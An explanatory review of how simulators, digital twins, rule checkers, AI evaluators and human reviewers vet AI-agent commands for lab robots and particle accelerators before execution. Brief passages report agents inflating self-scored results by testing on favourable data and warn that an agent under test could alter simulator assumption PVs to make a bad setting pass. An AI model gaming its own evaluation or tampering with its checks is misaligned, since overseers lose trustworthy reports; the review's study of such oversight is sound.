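The simulation rejects logistical errors, such as pipetting into a plate that still has its lid on, and blocks that need more tips or reagent than the laboratory has left. It detects volumes that would overflow a well or empty it too far, and some collisions that follow from the dimensions of the equipment. VERID also applies chemical compatibility rules to reject combinations of reagents that could react dangerously.

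### A rejected move and its unforeseen consequence

Delley and colleagues tested VERID in three case studies with food dyes and water, which are much cheaper than biological reagents. In one, the agent had to bring four dye stocks to specified concentrations. It proposed lowering all eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The simulation rejected the move because eight tips span at least 72.0 mm and the trough is only 71.2 mm long. Within the same turn, the agent changed its plan to mix the dye with seven tips, which span 63.0 mm, and then take samples in two groups of four.

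The new plan passed the simulation and caused no collision, but the measurements were wrong. The eighth channel appeared to deliver 28–47% less dye than the others. The agent stopped the protocol and designed an experiment to find the cause. With eight dry tips, all the channels delivered nearly the same amount. When the agent repeated the mixing with channels 2 to 8 and left channel 1 dry, the shortfall appeared in channel 1 instead.

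The eighth channel had been working correctly. Mixing had coated the inside of the other seven tips with concentrated dye, which later washed into the wells and added about 4.9 microlitres to each transfer. The extra dye also explained a second discrepancy. A transfer of 24 microlitres should deliver twice as much dye as one of 12, but the extra dye raised the amounts to 28.9 and 16.9, a ratio of 1.71, which is 14.5% too low.

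VERID recorded each transfer as the commanded volume and did not track a film of dye on the wall of a tip. The simulation had prevented a collision, but the agent's workaround had introduced an error that the simulation could not detect.

In another case study, such an error compounded over 11 steps, each meant to dilute dyes by half. The agent dispensed, mixed and withdrew liquid at the bottom of each well, where dense dye collected, so about 68–70% of the dye moved on at each step instead of 50%. Some tips also pressed against the floor of the well and became partly blocked. For three of the four dyes, each step diluted the liquid by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5. At a factor of 1.45, 11 steps give about a 60-fold dilution instead of the intended 2,048-fold.

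All of these operations were permissible in terms of volumes and tips. The agent suspected poor mixing, and a human operator found the two causes by watching video of the wells. After the agent raised the tips by 1.5 mm and mixed over a greater height, the average factors were between 1.92 and 1.99.

VERID's record was also useful after the dry run. When communication failed partway through the work on the fourth dye, the agent could continue from that point without repeating the first three.

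### Learning the missing physics

In the third case study, agents had to discover some of the missing physics. A program prepared mixtures of two dyes, and an agent tried to work out their composition using one plate, a limited number of tips and an overhead camera. Delley and colleagues scored the errors on a scale where zero is a perfect answer. One agent's score worsened from 247 to 307 over four rounds of experiments, because the concentrated dye it added saturated the camera and the small volumes varied too much. It wrote down limits to avoid both problems, and an agent that received these notes scored 58 on the next challenge.

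The comparison is based on single runs, and notes did not always help. Among agents allowed only one round, the score worsened from 142 without notes to 162 with them. Developers could still add a minimum transfer volume to an accounting simulation as a rule, though VERID currently stores such lessons as written notes for later agents. Delley and colleagues do not report how many faulty command blocks the simulation rejected or let through, so the case studies show which types of error it can catch but not how often it catches them.

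### Possible steps that make the data useless

Some experiments fail even though the robot follows its code exactly. PCR, a method of copying DNA, usually includes a control well without sample DNA. If a pipette tip touches the sample and then the control, it can carry DNA across, and the control no longer shows whether the reagents were clean. Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AEGIS* that the manufacturer's simulator for the Opentrons OT-2, a widely used laboratory robot, can accept code with this kind of error. Of the 11 supposedly correct protocols they collected from Opentrons' tutorials and library, two reused tips wrongly.

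The sequence of commands already contains the information needed to catch this error, but a simulator has no rule stating that the sequence is wrong for this experiment. AEGIS therefore gives a language model the robot's code and 22 rules for particular types of experiment. On 24 protocols, counting the two faulty tutorials as faulty, it reached an F1 score of 0.97, where 1 would mean no missed errors and no false alarms. Each deliberately altered protocol broke exactly one of the rules, so the test shows that AEGIS can apply its rules, but a mistake that no rule covers could still pass.

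Rules cannot detect a missing tip, an air bubble or an incomplete dispense, because the commands are the same whether or not the fault occurs. Setty and colleagues use a camera to look for these faults during the real run.

Collisions are an intermediate case. VERID could reject the eight-tip move by comparing two lengths, but checking whether a robotic arm will hit other equipment requires a model of shapes and movement. *PRISM* (Hsu, Setty and colleagues, 2026) uses both approaches for a laboratory with several robots. The control software first checks that each robot exists and can perform the requested action with the given arguments. A three-dimensional simulation then moves the virtual robots and reports collisions, missing plates and positions out of reach. The simulation runs in real time and still omits chemistry, biology and the behaviour of liquids. A researcher reviews each protocol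 after it passes.

The table lists which errors control-logic simulations catch and which they miss. It applies to simulations that use the real scripts and names and keep a record of the relevant state, as at 11-BM or in VERID. A mock that accepts any name would catch far fewer errors.

| Error | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Invented function | Caught | The test session loads the facility's real functions, and Python stops at a name that is not among them. |
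| Invented PV name | Usually caught | No simulated IOC answers for the name. A mock or black-hole IOC that accepts any name would hide the error. |
| Value outside the permitted range | Caught if the limits are listed | The simulation compares the number with the stored minimum and maximum. |
| Relative move instead of an absolute one | Visible in the record | The simulated motor keeps its position, but a person or program must compare the result with the request. |
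| Wrong order that makes a step impossible, such as emptying a well before filling it | Caught | The record shows an empty well when the command runs. |
| Wrong order in which every step remains possible | Missed without a specific rule | Each command is valid by itself. |
| Exhausted tips or reagent | Caught | The simulation subtracts what each command uses. |
| Pipetting into a lidded plate | Caught | The record includes the lid and the wells that it covers. |
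| Loss of the electron beam | Missed | The simulation stores the new magnet setting without calculating the electrons' path. |
| Overheating | Missed | No model of heat flow predicts the real temperature of the sample or equipment. |
| Collision | Mostly missed | The 11-BM simulator stores motor positions without modelling collisions. VERID catches collisions that follow from its stored dimensions. |
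| Missing tip or air bubble | Missed | The fault occurs in the hardware, and the commands are the same with or without it. |
| Useless data, such as blank images or badly mixed samples | Missed | The simulation does not predict what the instrument would measure. |

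## Judging a dry run by the changes it makes

Code can finish running in a simulator and still do the wrong thing, so checking it requires comparing what it changed with what the scientist wanted. EnvTrace, which van der Vleuten and colleagues built around the 11-BM simulator, automates this comparison for test requests with known answers. It runs a reference solution and the agent's code separately, then compares their effects on the simulated beamline rather than their text. A new request during an experiment has no reference solution, so the judgment has to come from fixed rules, a human reviewer or another AI model.

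### Recording and aligning two traces

EnvTrace stores the effects of each run as an execution trace, a time-ordered list of changes. Every entry contains a PV's name, its new value and the time of the change. A measurement typically adds three entries, for the exposure time, the start of the exposure and the end of the exposure.

It then lines up the two traces with `SequenceMatcher`, a standard Python tool that finds the stretches two sequences have in common, much as a word processor compares two drafts. Each row of the alignment pairs an entry from the reference with an entry from the agent's trace, or leaves one side blank if an entry has no counterpart. The match rate is

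match rate = rows with the same PV and value / all rows.

A missing command and an extra command both lower the rate, because each leaves a row without a match.

For the timing, EnvTrace uses only the matching rows. It fits a straight line to the times in the agent's trace plotted against those in the reference. A slope of 1 means that the two runs kept the same pace, and a quantity called R² measures how closely the points follow the line. The timing score is

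timing = 0.4 × R² + 0.2 × slope score + 0.2 × duration score + 0.2 × interval score.

The slope score drops as the slope moves away from 1. The duration score falls from 1 to 0 as the difference in total time grows from zero to 25%. The interval score also falls from 1 to 0 as the average error in the gaps between entries grows from zero to 100%.

A heating stage changes gradually, so EnvTrace compares the whole temperature curve:

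temperature = 0.7 × e^(−m/15) + 0.3 × e^(−f/15),

where m is the average difference between the two curves and f is the difference at the end, both in °C. If both are 5 °C, the score is 0.72.

The full score combines these parts. For a task without heating, it is

full score = 0.8 × match rate + 0.2 × timing,

and for a task with heating, it is

full score = 0.6 × match rate + 0.2 × timing + 0.2 × temperature.

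Van der Vleuten and colleagues give the match rate the most weight because a wrong operation or value is a fundamental error, while valid programs can differ in pace. For instance, code that measures a sample every 20 °C could heat it continuously or pause at each step. The detector takes the same series of measurements either way, but the temperature curves differ.

### A stricter test

EnvTrace also has a pass/fail test, which van der Vleuten and colleagues call "EnvTrace accuracy". To pass, the code must cause exactly the same sequence of changes as the reference, except for temperature changes, with numerical values within 0.001 of the reference's. R² must also be at least 0.90, the slope must be between 0.8 and 1.2, the total time must be within 25% of the reference, and the average error in the intervals can't exceed 100%. For tasks with heating, the average and final temperature differences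 can't exceed 5 °C.

These timing limits allow some differences in interpretation. One request in an earlier set of tests was to measure a sample for 1 second every 10 seconds for a minute. This could mean starting an exposure every 10 seconds, or waiting 10 seconds after each exposure and so starting one every 11 seconds. Both programs take six exposures, and the slope is about 1.1, so either would pass when compared with the other. If each exposure lasted 5 seconds, the first interpretation would give six exposures and the second would give four, so one program would fail the test.

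The test can also fail correct code. When van der Vleuten and colleagues ran reference solutions for the simple tasks against themselves, only 89.4% passed, because the simulated devices respond at slightly different speeds each time. The average full score was 98.1%. On the longer tasks, all the reference solutions passed. A facility that used the strict test to approve short commands would reject correct code about once in ten runs, unless it loosened the timing limits or ignored timing for commands where it doesn't matter.

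### Similar scores for a fault and a good alternative

Qwen2.5-Coder's script with the invented function `sam.aligned()` moved the sample but never aligned it. Half of the changes matched the reference, and the timing of that half was perfect:

0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.60.

A third of this score comes from the timing of a script that stopped partway through. EnvTrace calculates the timing score only from changes that match, so the commands that never ran do not lower it.

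In the map scan, code that works gets a similar score. The reference solution measures each column from bottom to top and then returns to the start of the next column. GPT-5, set to a high level of reasoning, wrote a zigzag scan that reverses direction at the end of each row. It measures the same 12 points with 11 motor movements instead of 13. Its full score was

0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.871 = 0.654.

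In the published alignment, 24 of the 40 rows match. Only one of those 24 is a motor movement. The others are detector changes, which are the same wherever the sample is. The zigzag also lost about 40% of the duration score because it was 10% faster than the reference, taking about 80 seconds instead of 89.

| Code | Match rate | Timing | Full score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, move and align | 100% | 0.999 | 1.00 | Correct |
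| GPT-5, zigzag map | 60% | 0.871 | 0.654 | Measures all 12 points |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, move and align | 50% | 1.000 | 0.60 | Moves the sample but never aligns it |
| Athene-v2, map with relative moves | 47% | 0.780 | 0.531 | Measures 3 of the 12 points and leaves the rectangle |

The valid zigzag scores only 0.054 higher than the script with the invented function. Van der Vleuten and colleagues suggest that a score above 90% usually indicates reliable code, 70–90% indicates largely correct code with minor flaws, and below 60% almost always indicates a significant failure. The zigzag falls between 60% and 70%, a range their guide doesn't cover.

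A dangerous error can score much higher. Suppose the correct code moves a motor to +10 and takes one measurement, causing four changes, but the agent writes −10. Three of the four changes still match, so with perfect timing the full score is 0.80. The same error in a sequence of 40 changes scores 0.98. Such an average treats every change as equally important, although one wrong movement may matter more than all the others together. A facility could use the score to compare models over many tasks, but a score threshold would be a poor way to decide whether to run one piece of code.

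The zigzag uses relative moves, so it covers the right area only if the sample starts at the origin, a weakness the score does not reflect. From a starting position of x = 1 mm, it would scan from 1.0 to 1.3 mm, while the reference would still scan from 0 to 0.3 mm. The dry run can reveal this only if the simulator starts from the beamline's current settings. The zigzag also finishes at x = 0 instead of x = 0.3 mm, which would shift any relative move that came next.

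For a map, comparing the sample's positions at the start of each exposure would make more sense. The reference and the zigzag have the same 12 positions in a different order, while Athene-v2's code has only three of them. This comparison would be wrong for a sample that changes during the experiment, for example from X-ray damage, because the order of the measurements then affects the data. As a further improvement, Van der Vleuten and colleagues suggest comparing simulated X-ray data instead of motor positions. That would need a simulator with much more physics.

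### Scores for 31 models and two scientists

Van der Vleuten and colleagues tested 31 language models, including variants of the same model, on 116 simple tasks of one or a few lines and 20 complex tasks with loops or conditions. They ran every request three times per model and averaged the results. Two scientists and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the reference solutions together, and the team checked them in the simulator. Each task has one to four references, usually more than one, and EnvTrace keeps the best score.

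On the simple tasks, all the closed models and the largest open one, Qwen3-Coder with 480 billion parameters, had full scores above 95%. Most of the other open models scored below 60%. Much of that gap came from the prompt. Qwen2.5-Coder scored 98.5% with 2,000 words of instructions about the beamline, but 37.6% with 5,000 words.

Two beamline scientists also wrote code for the complex tasks. They corrected their drafts in the simulator before EnvTrace scored them.

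| Author of the code | Full score | Strict test | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamline scientist 1 | 93.5% | 55.0% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 90.7% | 48.3% | 61.4% |
| Grok-4 Fast | 90.3% | 60.0% | 57.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.1% | 53.3% | 57.2% |
| Beamline scientist 2 | 84.6% | 40.0% | 48.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder, 480 billion parameters | 81.6% | 31.7% | 49.9% |
| Athene-v2 | 58.1% | 5.0% | 57.2% |
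| Qwen2.5-Coder | 42.7% | 5.0% | 57.0% |

The best models had about the same scores as the scientists. With only 20 tasks, each one is worth 5 percentage points, so Grok-4 Fast and the first scientist differ by one task on the strict test. The runs date from 2025, when some of the models were already a year old. Nobody appears to have published EnvTrace scores for newer models, so the table is more useful as evidence about the scoring method than as a ranking of today's agents.

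Results on the strict test depend heavily on how a request is interpreted. Expert scientists failed about half of the tasks with code they had already debugged, and Van der Vleuten and colleagues attribute most of these mismatches to ambiguous requests. For instance, after a series of measurements, one scientist may leave the sample where it is and another may return it to the start.

The last column shows CodeBLEU, which measures how similar two pieces of code are in structure and wording. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Athene-v2 have the same CodeBLEU score, but their full scores differ by 30 points. Both scientists have lower CodeBLEU scores than Athene-v2. Across the models, most CodeBLEU scores are between 40% and 60%, while full scores range from 0 to about 90%.

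In *VISION*, Mathur, Yager and colleagues (2024) had relied on textual measures like this to test the first version of the assistant. The best model's code was identical to a reference solution in 83.3% of 120 short tasks, but they could not tell how many of the other answers would also have worked. They were already developing a simulated environment to find out. EnvTrace can recognise working code that differs from the reference. When one request called for a Bluesky map scan, GPT-4o used a different function from the reference, and all 94 changes still matched. Small differences in timing reduced the full score to 97.4%.

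### Requests without a reference answer

Developers can write reference solutions for test questions in advance. A new request during an experiment has no reference solution, because a scientist who already had the correct code would not need an agent to write it. A facility can therefore use EnvTrace's scores to help choose a model or check a new prompt, but not to approve a new request.

VISION lets the user judge the trace instead. The 2024 version had no simulator, but the user could edit or confirm the generated code before VISION sent it to the beamline. The current interface adds a simulation step. The user types or speaks a request, reads the code and can run it on the simulated beamline. VISION then displays the changed PVs and any Python errors. The user can correct the code and simulate it again, or ask an AI model for an evaluation.

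Some requests contain enough information for an automatic check. The request for the map scan gives the ranges, the step sizes and the exposure time, so a program could calculate the 12 positions and look for them in the trace. The program would need no reference solution, and it would accept the zigzag and reject Athene-v2's code. But somebody would have to write a check for each type of experiment, and many requests are less precise.

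### Rules about forbidden states

A rule can reject a dangerous state without information about what the scientist wanted. Bluesky includes simple checks of this kind. A Bluesky plan produces messages that describe each step but do not communicate with hardware. According to NSLS-II's *Simulation and Error Checking*, a user can therefore pass a plan to a function such as `check_limits` instead of to the program that would execute it.

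Separate limits on each motor don't rule out unsafe combinations of positions. *Dynamic Limits for Two Motors*, from the beamline controls group at the Advanced Photon Source (BCDA-APS), gives the example of a diffractometer, an instrument with two rotating arms that can collide. To prevent this, one arm's angle, 2θ, must stay at least 3 degrees above the other's, θ. Suppose a script moves θ from 10 to 30 degrees and 2θ from 20 to 60. The starting and final positions are both safe, but if θ moves first, it reaches 30 degrees while 2θ is still at 20, which breaks the rule.

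A program that applies the rule after every entry in the trace would find this error. It could still miss a collision if both arms moved at once, because the published 11-BM trace has one entry for each completed movement and none for the positions in between. To catch such a collision, the simulator would have to record intermediate positions and move each arm at a realistic speed.

Rules can also cover the order of events. TNO-ESI's general-purpose tool *TRACE* checks execution traces against rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. One such rule might be that the detector never starts while the sample is moving. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) cites a study in which a syntax checker, a compiler and a model checker raised the success rate of AI-written code for industrial controllers from 47% to 72%. A model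 checker searches the states that a program can reach for any that break a rule.

*Virtual commissioning of the Korea Light Source Hard X-ray Nanoprobe beamline* (2026) describes HANBIT, an assistant that works on a simulated copy of a beamline that will receive its first X-rays in 2029. HANBIT's several layers of fixed rules remove calls to unknown functions and any action that needs an X-ray energy outside the beamline's range of 5–25 keV. On real hardware, the rules also block measurements until the user confirms that a sample is in place.

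Some of HANBIT's rules add steps to the list of actions the model wrote. One inserts a full alignment of the beamline if a request changes the energy by 1 keV or more. In one demonstration, a move from 10 keV to 8.979 keV, where copper begins to absorb X-rays more strongly, was just large enough to trigger this rule. The dry run has to include these added steps, since the final list may differ from the model's.

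Fixed rules are fast and give the same result every time, but they reject only what someone thought to forbid. If a scientist asks for a measurement of iron and the agent selects the energy for copper, the energy is still within HANBIT's permitted range, so the trace breaks no rule even though the experiment measures the wrong element.

### Human review of the trace

A human reviewer can consider the purpose of the experiment. NSLS-II's *Inspect or rehearse a plan (“simulation mode”)* recommends that users display the steps of a Bluesky plan and check that they match what they intended. A trace also shows the results of the steps, including those inside functions the reviewer hasn't read, but reading it is tedious. The small map scan produces 38 entries, most of them about the detector, and the reviewer has to work out the sample's path from the movements in between.

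A plot makes some errors much easier to notice. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) studies VISION-CC, a successor to VISION in which a team of AI agents ran experiments at 11-BM under the guidance of one scientist. In one experiment, the team had set the smallest step between measurements to 0.01 mm. The lead agent checked the setting and confirmed it, but the scientist then saw on a plot that the measurements were still 0.05 mm apart. Another agent found and corrected the fault in the code.

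The lead agent had checked that the number was in the right place but not that it had any effect. A dry-run trace could have revealed the fault earlier if the simulation had included the program that chose the measurement positions and someone had looked at those positions rather than the setting.

Luthra and colleagues used AI models to reconstruct from the team's messages who had introduced, noticed and fixed each error. Across the three experiments, the scientist caught an agent's error in 8–18% of all corrections, and the lead agent caught another participant's error in 18–25%. The scientist often noticed results that made no physical sense, while agents tended to find faults in code and logs. The scientist also made mistakes, including a request with a value that was wrong by a factor of ten, which the lead agent identified. A reviewer who compared a trace with that request would have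 approved the wrong value. These figures come from one scientist at one beamline and leave out errors that nobody noticed.

Reviewers also disagree about what counts as correct. HANBIT's developers tested it with 228 requests, and its responses passed an automated test 98.2% of the time. Two experienced beamline scientists then judged the same responses and accepted 67.3% on average. They agreed with each other on 66.2%. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.23.

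By these percentages, both experts accepted 115 responses, both rejected 36, and they disagreed on the other 77. The automated test failed only four responses, so it passed at least 32 that both experts rejected. That is a substantial number of false passes, even if every disagreement was a matter of taste. The test compared the agent's actions with a list of expected ones, but an experienced operator might still object to a missing parameter or poor settings.

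In one ambiguous case, the request was to "set it up" for an X-ray absorption measurement of iron. One expert expected the assistant to prepare the settings and wait, while the other expected it to start the scan. A trace shows which it did, but a reviewer's approval depends on which they had in mind. The scientist who made the request is therefore a better judge of its meaning than a colleague, though not necessarily of whether the action is safe.

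### Evaluation by another AI model

VISION's optional AI evaluation is quicker than a careful human review. After a simulation, GPT-5 receives the scientist's request, the code, the recorded PV changes and the code-writing model's instructions about the beamline. It then comments briefly on whether they are consistent. This evaluation can accept a zigzag scan as fulfilling the request, unlike EnvTrace's score, and can detect that the agent chose copper instead of iron, which a fixed rule can't.

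Van der Vleuten and colleagues illustrate the evaluator with examples, including one in which it suggests a correction, but they do not measure how often it is right. It may also repeat the original model's mistakes. Both models work from the same description of the beamline, so if that description misstates what a function does, the original model can write incorrect code and the evaluator can approve it. The recorded changes reduce this risk only if the evaluator checks them closely enough to detect the contradiction.

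An agent that evaluates its own work is an even weaker safeguard. Luthra and colleagues cite research by Zhong and colleagues in which agents that scored their own machine-learning results inflated them, for example by testing on a favourable part of the data. In response, Zhong and colleagues had a separate agent do the scoring and another audit the record of the work. In a staging environment, the simulator can similarly record the trace and send it directly to the evaluator, so that the agent under test can't choose or summarise the evidence.

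Fixed rules are the most suitable of these methods for an automatic veto, because a facility can test them in advance and they always give the same result for the same input. An AI evaluation is more useful for flagging a particular step for the reviewer to recheck than for giving permission to proceed. Luthra and colleagues similarly distinguish operational checks, which facilities can often automate, from scientific interpretation, which often needs human judgment.

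None of these methods can determine what an ambiguous request means, so it may be better for the agent to ask before it writes any code. HANBIT's developers are adding a step that asks users to clarify such requests. EnvTrace's benchmark cannot reward this, because asking a question does not change any PVs. GPT-5, on its lowest reasoning setting, sometimes lost points by answering a simple request to move the sample stage with a question about the exposure time. That question was unnecessary, but a necessary one would have lost just as many points.

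## High-fidelity twins and how they are kept matched to the machine

A control-logic simulation records a new magnet setting but not its effect on the beam. A physics-based twin also calculates that effect, which helps a reviewer or a rule-based check catch commands that are valid and within limits but still harmful. The calculation is only as good as the match between the twin and the machine, and that match has to be renewed as the machine changes.

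### From a magnet setting to lost electrons

A quadrupole magnet focuses the beam in one direction, for example horizontally, and spreads it in the other. The current in its coils determines how steeply the magnetic field rises away from the magnet's centre. The magnet's strength depends on this gradient and on the beam's momentum:

k ≈ 0.3 × g / p,

with the strength k in 1/m², the gradient g in tesla per metre and the momentum p in GeV/c. A gradient of 6.7 T/m gives a strength of 2 per square metre at 1 GeV/c but only 1 at 2 GeV/c, so a twin with the wrong beam energy miscalculates every magnet.

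Simulations carry the beam through the magnets in one of two ways. A particle-tracking code moves a cloud of simulated particles through one component after another. The centre of the cloud gives the beam's position, its spread gives the beam's size, and particles that reach the wall of the beam pipe count as lost. An envelope code skips the individual particles. It stores the beam's size, its spread of angles and the correlation between them in a "beam matrix" σ, and updates this with each component's transfer matrix R:

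σ(after) = R × σ(before) × Rᵀ,

where Rᵀ is R with its rows and columns swapped. Hassan, Shelbaya and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Accelerator Tuning via Model-Coupled Optics and Bayesian Steering*, use an envelope code for their twin of ISAC, an accelerator for rare isotopes at the TRIUMF laboratory in Vancouver. On a single thread of a desktop processor, it finds focusing settings for 24 adjustable elements in two to three seconds.

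The effect of one magnet is simple enough to calculate by hand. Suppose a beam enters a quadrupole with a size of 0.5 mm and a spread of angles of 0.05 milliradians, with no correlation between the two. The magnet is 0.1 m long and has a strength of 2 per square metre. Its focal length f is 1 / (2 × 0.1) = 5 m. At a distance d = 4 m beyond the magnet, the vertical size in millimetres follows from

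size² = (1 + d/f)² × 0.5² + (d × 0.05)²,

which gives 0.92 mm. If an agent doubles the strength, the focal length falls to 2.5 m and the vertical size grows to 1.32 mm. The horizontal calculation has a minus sign in place of the plus. The horizontal size grows too, from 0.22 to 0.36 mm, because the stronger magnet brings the beam to a focus too early and it has started to spread again.

Now suppose the walls of the beam pipe are 5 mm above and below the centre, and the beam has a bell-shaped (normal) profile. Practically no electrons hit the walls at the original strength, and about 1 in 7,000 do at the doubled strength. If the facility tolerates a loss of 1 in 1,000, the change passes.

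The weakest part of this prediction is the shape of the beam's edges. Real beams can have a faint halo of stray particles around the core. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (Rajput, Lin and colleagues, 2025) notes that suitable physics models of halo losses are sometimes lacking, and that even the halo of a high-power beam can cause damage. A twin can therefore predict a beam's size well but underestimate its losses.

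### Different simulators for different sections

LUME, SLAC's modelling package, lets developers divide an accelerator into stages and choose a simulator for each, because no single simulator is best for the whole machine. Near the source, for example, the electrons are slow and their mutual repulsion strongly affects the beam, so simulating the beam there takes a slow, detailed calculation.

Roussel and colleagues give the example of CuHXR, the LCLS line that uses the original copper accelerator to produce hard X-rays. Its stages include the injector, the main accelerator, and the transport and diagnostic sections after it. Each stage is a separate LUME model with properties called `initial_particles` and `final_particles`. LUME runs the stages in order and passes each stage's final particles, with their positions and momenta, to the next. A change in the injector alters the beam everywhere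 downstream, as it would on the real machine, but an error in the injector model also affects every later stage.

For the injector, users can choose between Impact, a detailed beam simulation, and a faster surrogate model. The surrogate may be good enough when an agent adjusts a magnet near the end of the line, because the injector stage then only has to supply a realistic beam. The detailed simulation is safer when the agent changes the injector itself, especially to settings outside the surrogate's training data. The whole chain behaves as one model with one set of PVs whichever simulators are running, so the record of a dry run needs to include which one was used for each stage.

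Roussel and colleagues describe how the software works but do not compare the staged model's predictions with the real beam. Tseng reported that in November 2025 SLAC had prototype twins for many subsystems of the copper accelerator and was starting to connect them. Auralee Edelen, who leads the work, said that a true twin of LCLS would also need components such as the cooling systems.

### A twin generated from one description of the accelerator

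Building a twin by hand means describing every magnet at least twice, once for the control system and once for the simulation. If the two descriptions disagree, a command meant for one magnet may change a different one in the simulation. Brynes and colleagues avoid this by generating both halves of their twin from a single description in a format called LAURA. The entry for a magnet contains its length, position and strength, and the PVs that control it.

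A program called SARABI reads this description and creates the virtual IOCs. Additional PVs, whose names start with `SIM-`, hold simulation results such as the beam's properties at each component. A second program, SIMBA, converts the same description into input files for several simulation codes and can switch codes between sections. If a magnet moves or gets a new name, staff have to correct only one entry. However, a mistake in that entry reaches both halves, so they will agree with each other but differ from the machine.

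When a script changes a virtual magnet's current, SIMBA looks for an earlier run with the same settings. If it finds one, the twin returns the stored results. Otherwise, SIMBA takes the stored beam at the entrance to the first changed section and recalculates from there. The twin can check for changes continuously or wait for a trigger. Waiting for a trigger suits a script that adjusts several magnets before taking a measurement.

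The choice of simulation code is a PV, and so are assumptions about the incoming beam, such as its charge. This is convenient for researchers, but an agent under test should not be able to write to these PVs, because it could replace an accurate simulation with a rough one or make a bad setting look acceptable by changing the assumed beam.

Brynes and colleagues compared the twin with measurements at CLARA, the test accelerator at Daresbury. They measured the length of electron bunches while varying a bunch compressor, a set of magnets that shortens bunches by sending electrons of different energies along paths of different lengths. The twin reproduced the trend and put the shortest bunch at a similar compressor setting, but the lengths did not match perfectly. Brynes and colleagues suggest the measurements may be partly responsible, because they depended on knowing the beam's focusing at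 the measuring device, and the team had not optimised that focusing at each step.

On this evidence, the twin could show whether a proposed setting would shorten or lengthen the bunch, but it would be a poor basis for enforcing a precise limit. The paper makes no other comparison with a real beam. At the ISIS neutron source, the team compared a neural network with another simulation, because ISIS was still moving to EPICS. They also generated a twin of UK XFEL, a proposed X-ray laser that has no beam to measure yet.

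At CLARA, an update takes a few seconds if the low-energy injector has already been simulated. The team achieves this speed by tracking only 4,096 particles, which is enough to estimate a beam's size but not a small loss. In the quadrupole example, where 1 electron in 7,000 hits the wall, a simulation with 4,096 equally weighted particles would usually lose one particle or none.

Brynes and colleagues say staff must carefully cross-check the twin's results against measured beam parameters before letting it adjust the accelerator. They see no general way to do this, so each facility has to establish for itself that its twin is reliable. Until then, the system is a digital shadow by their definition. The same condition makes sense for dry runs, because a staging environment's results determine which commands reach a magnet, even though the environment may never write to one itself.

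### Geometry and motion in a robotic laboratory

In a robotic laboratory, a twin's fidelity depends largely on how accurately it reproduces where things are and how they move. In *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra built the twin as well as used it. The user supplies photographs, the addresses of the devices' programming interfaces and, where available, model numbers. An agent searches for existing design files for each device. If it finds none, it estimates the dimensions from documentation and objects of known size, builds an approximate 3D model from simple shapes, and adds moving parts with limits on how far they can move.

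The first layout comes from the photographs and is too rough for planning a robot's movements. To calibrate it, a robot records colour and depth images from several positions with a camera on its wrist. The agent renders the same views in the twin and shifts the virtual equipment until the two sets of images line up. The virtual devices have the same programming interfaces as the real ones but different network addresses. A monitoring program copies the real devices' status into the twin.

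Agents then use the twin to plan movements. The planning software models the robot as spheres and the equipment as meshes and boxes, then searches for a path that the robot, its gripper and any plate it holds can follow without hitting anything. In one experiment, the system made cadmium sulfide quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow under ultraviolet light. It sent 236 commands to a liquid-handling robot to fill a 96-well plate, then used 19 robotic stages to transfer the plate, seal it and load it into an optical reader.

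The real robot could often follow the planned transport movements directly. Grasping and insertion were more sensitive to small errors in the twin, so cameras and force sensors guided the last few millimetres. One plate had to fit into the drawer of a chemical analyser with a clearance of only 0.39 mm on each side in one direction and 0.19 mm in the other.

The drawer shows what a geometric model can and cannot predict. In the twin, the agent found that a fully opened gripper would hit the drawer's front panel, but that moving each finger outward by 1 mm was enough to release the plate. The first plan was to pull the drawer open with magnets on the gripper, but in physical trials the magnets came loose before it was fully open. The agent then planned to hook a finger behind the panel instead, and it refined the twin with the new observations.

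The discrepancy was even larger for a vial holder that the system designed and 3D-printed. The twin predicted the holder's position on the printer from the print layout and the printer's final position. In a wrist-camera image, the holder's centre was about 12.5 mm from the predicted position, and the holder was rotated 3.44 degrees from the predicted orientation. The holder was 120 mm long and had to fit into a slot with 0.25 mm to spare on each side. If the robot had relied on the prediction and carried the angular error to the slot, each end of the holder would have been about 3.6 mm out of line. Instead, the robot updated its grasp from the image, checked the alignment again above the slot and used force sensing to insert the holder.

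Bai and colleagues achieved a closer match with a model of liquid moving through tubes. RoboChem-Flex, a system for light-driven chemistry, pumps small packets of liquid through a reactor. The agent used five test runs to calibrate the volume of tubing between sensors. From the reactor's inlet to its outlet, this was 3,923 microlitres. At a constant flow, the travel time is

time = volume / flow rate,

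so at 0.78 mL per minute a packet should take 302 seconds. In runs that the agent had not used for calibration, all 12 measured times, which ranged from 5 to 10 minutes, were within 1.4 seconds of the predictions. The model also worked when the pump paused. It predicted that one packet would take 94.6 seconds to pass the outlet, and the measured time was 94.5 seconds.

The agent also built a more elaborate model that included gas compression and resistance to flow. Both models had an average error of about 1.8 microlitres on the test packets, so the simpler one was enough to predict arrival times. These tests used a single solvent with the lamp off, and the 12 arrival times came from only four runs. Neither model represents a packet breaking up, which happened to one packet in the later chemistry experiments.

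### Starting from the machine's present state

The easiest part of matching a twin to a machine is copying the machine's settings. Van der Vleuten and colleagues do this with archived PV values from 11-BM. CLARA's twin can use a snapshot recorded by the middle layer CATAP or follow the machine live. LUME can synchronise with the machine periodically or load a past state, for example to investigate why an earlier command failed.

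A control-room setting can differ from what the hardware is doing. If a magnet's power supply has switched off, the setting may still be 100 amperes while the real current is zero. *Machine learning assisted Bayesian calibration of an accelerator digital twin* (Kelly, Brown and colleagues, 2026) therefore used measured currents instead of settings for a twin of the Booster, a ring at Brookhaven that prepares particles for larger accelerators.

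Readings can also be wrong. Bai and colleagues found that some devices failed without reporting an error through their programming interfaces. A twin that copies such a device's status will show the failed action as successful, and the next dry run will start from the wrong state. Other quantities have no reading at all. For example, a human operator had to help establish how deep RoboChem-Flex's needle should go into a vial because the depth could not be measured with the cameras.

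### How an offset causes a false pass

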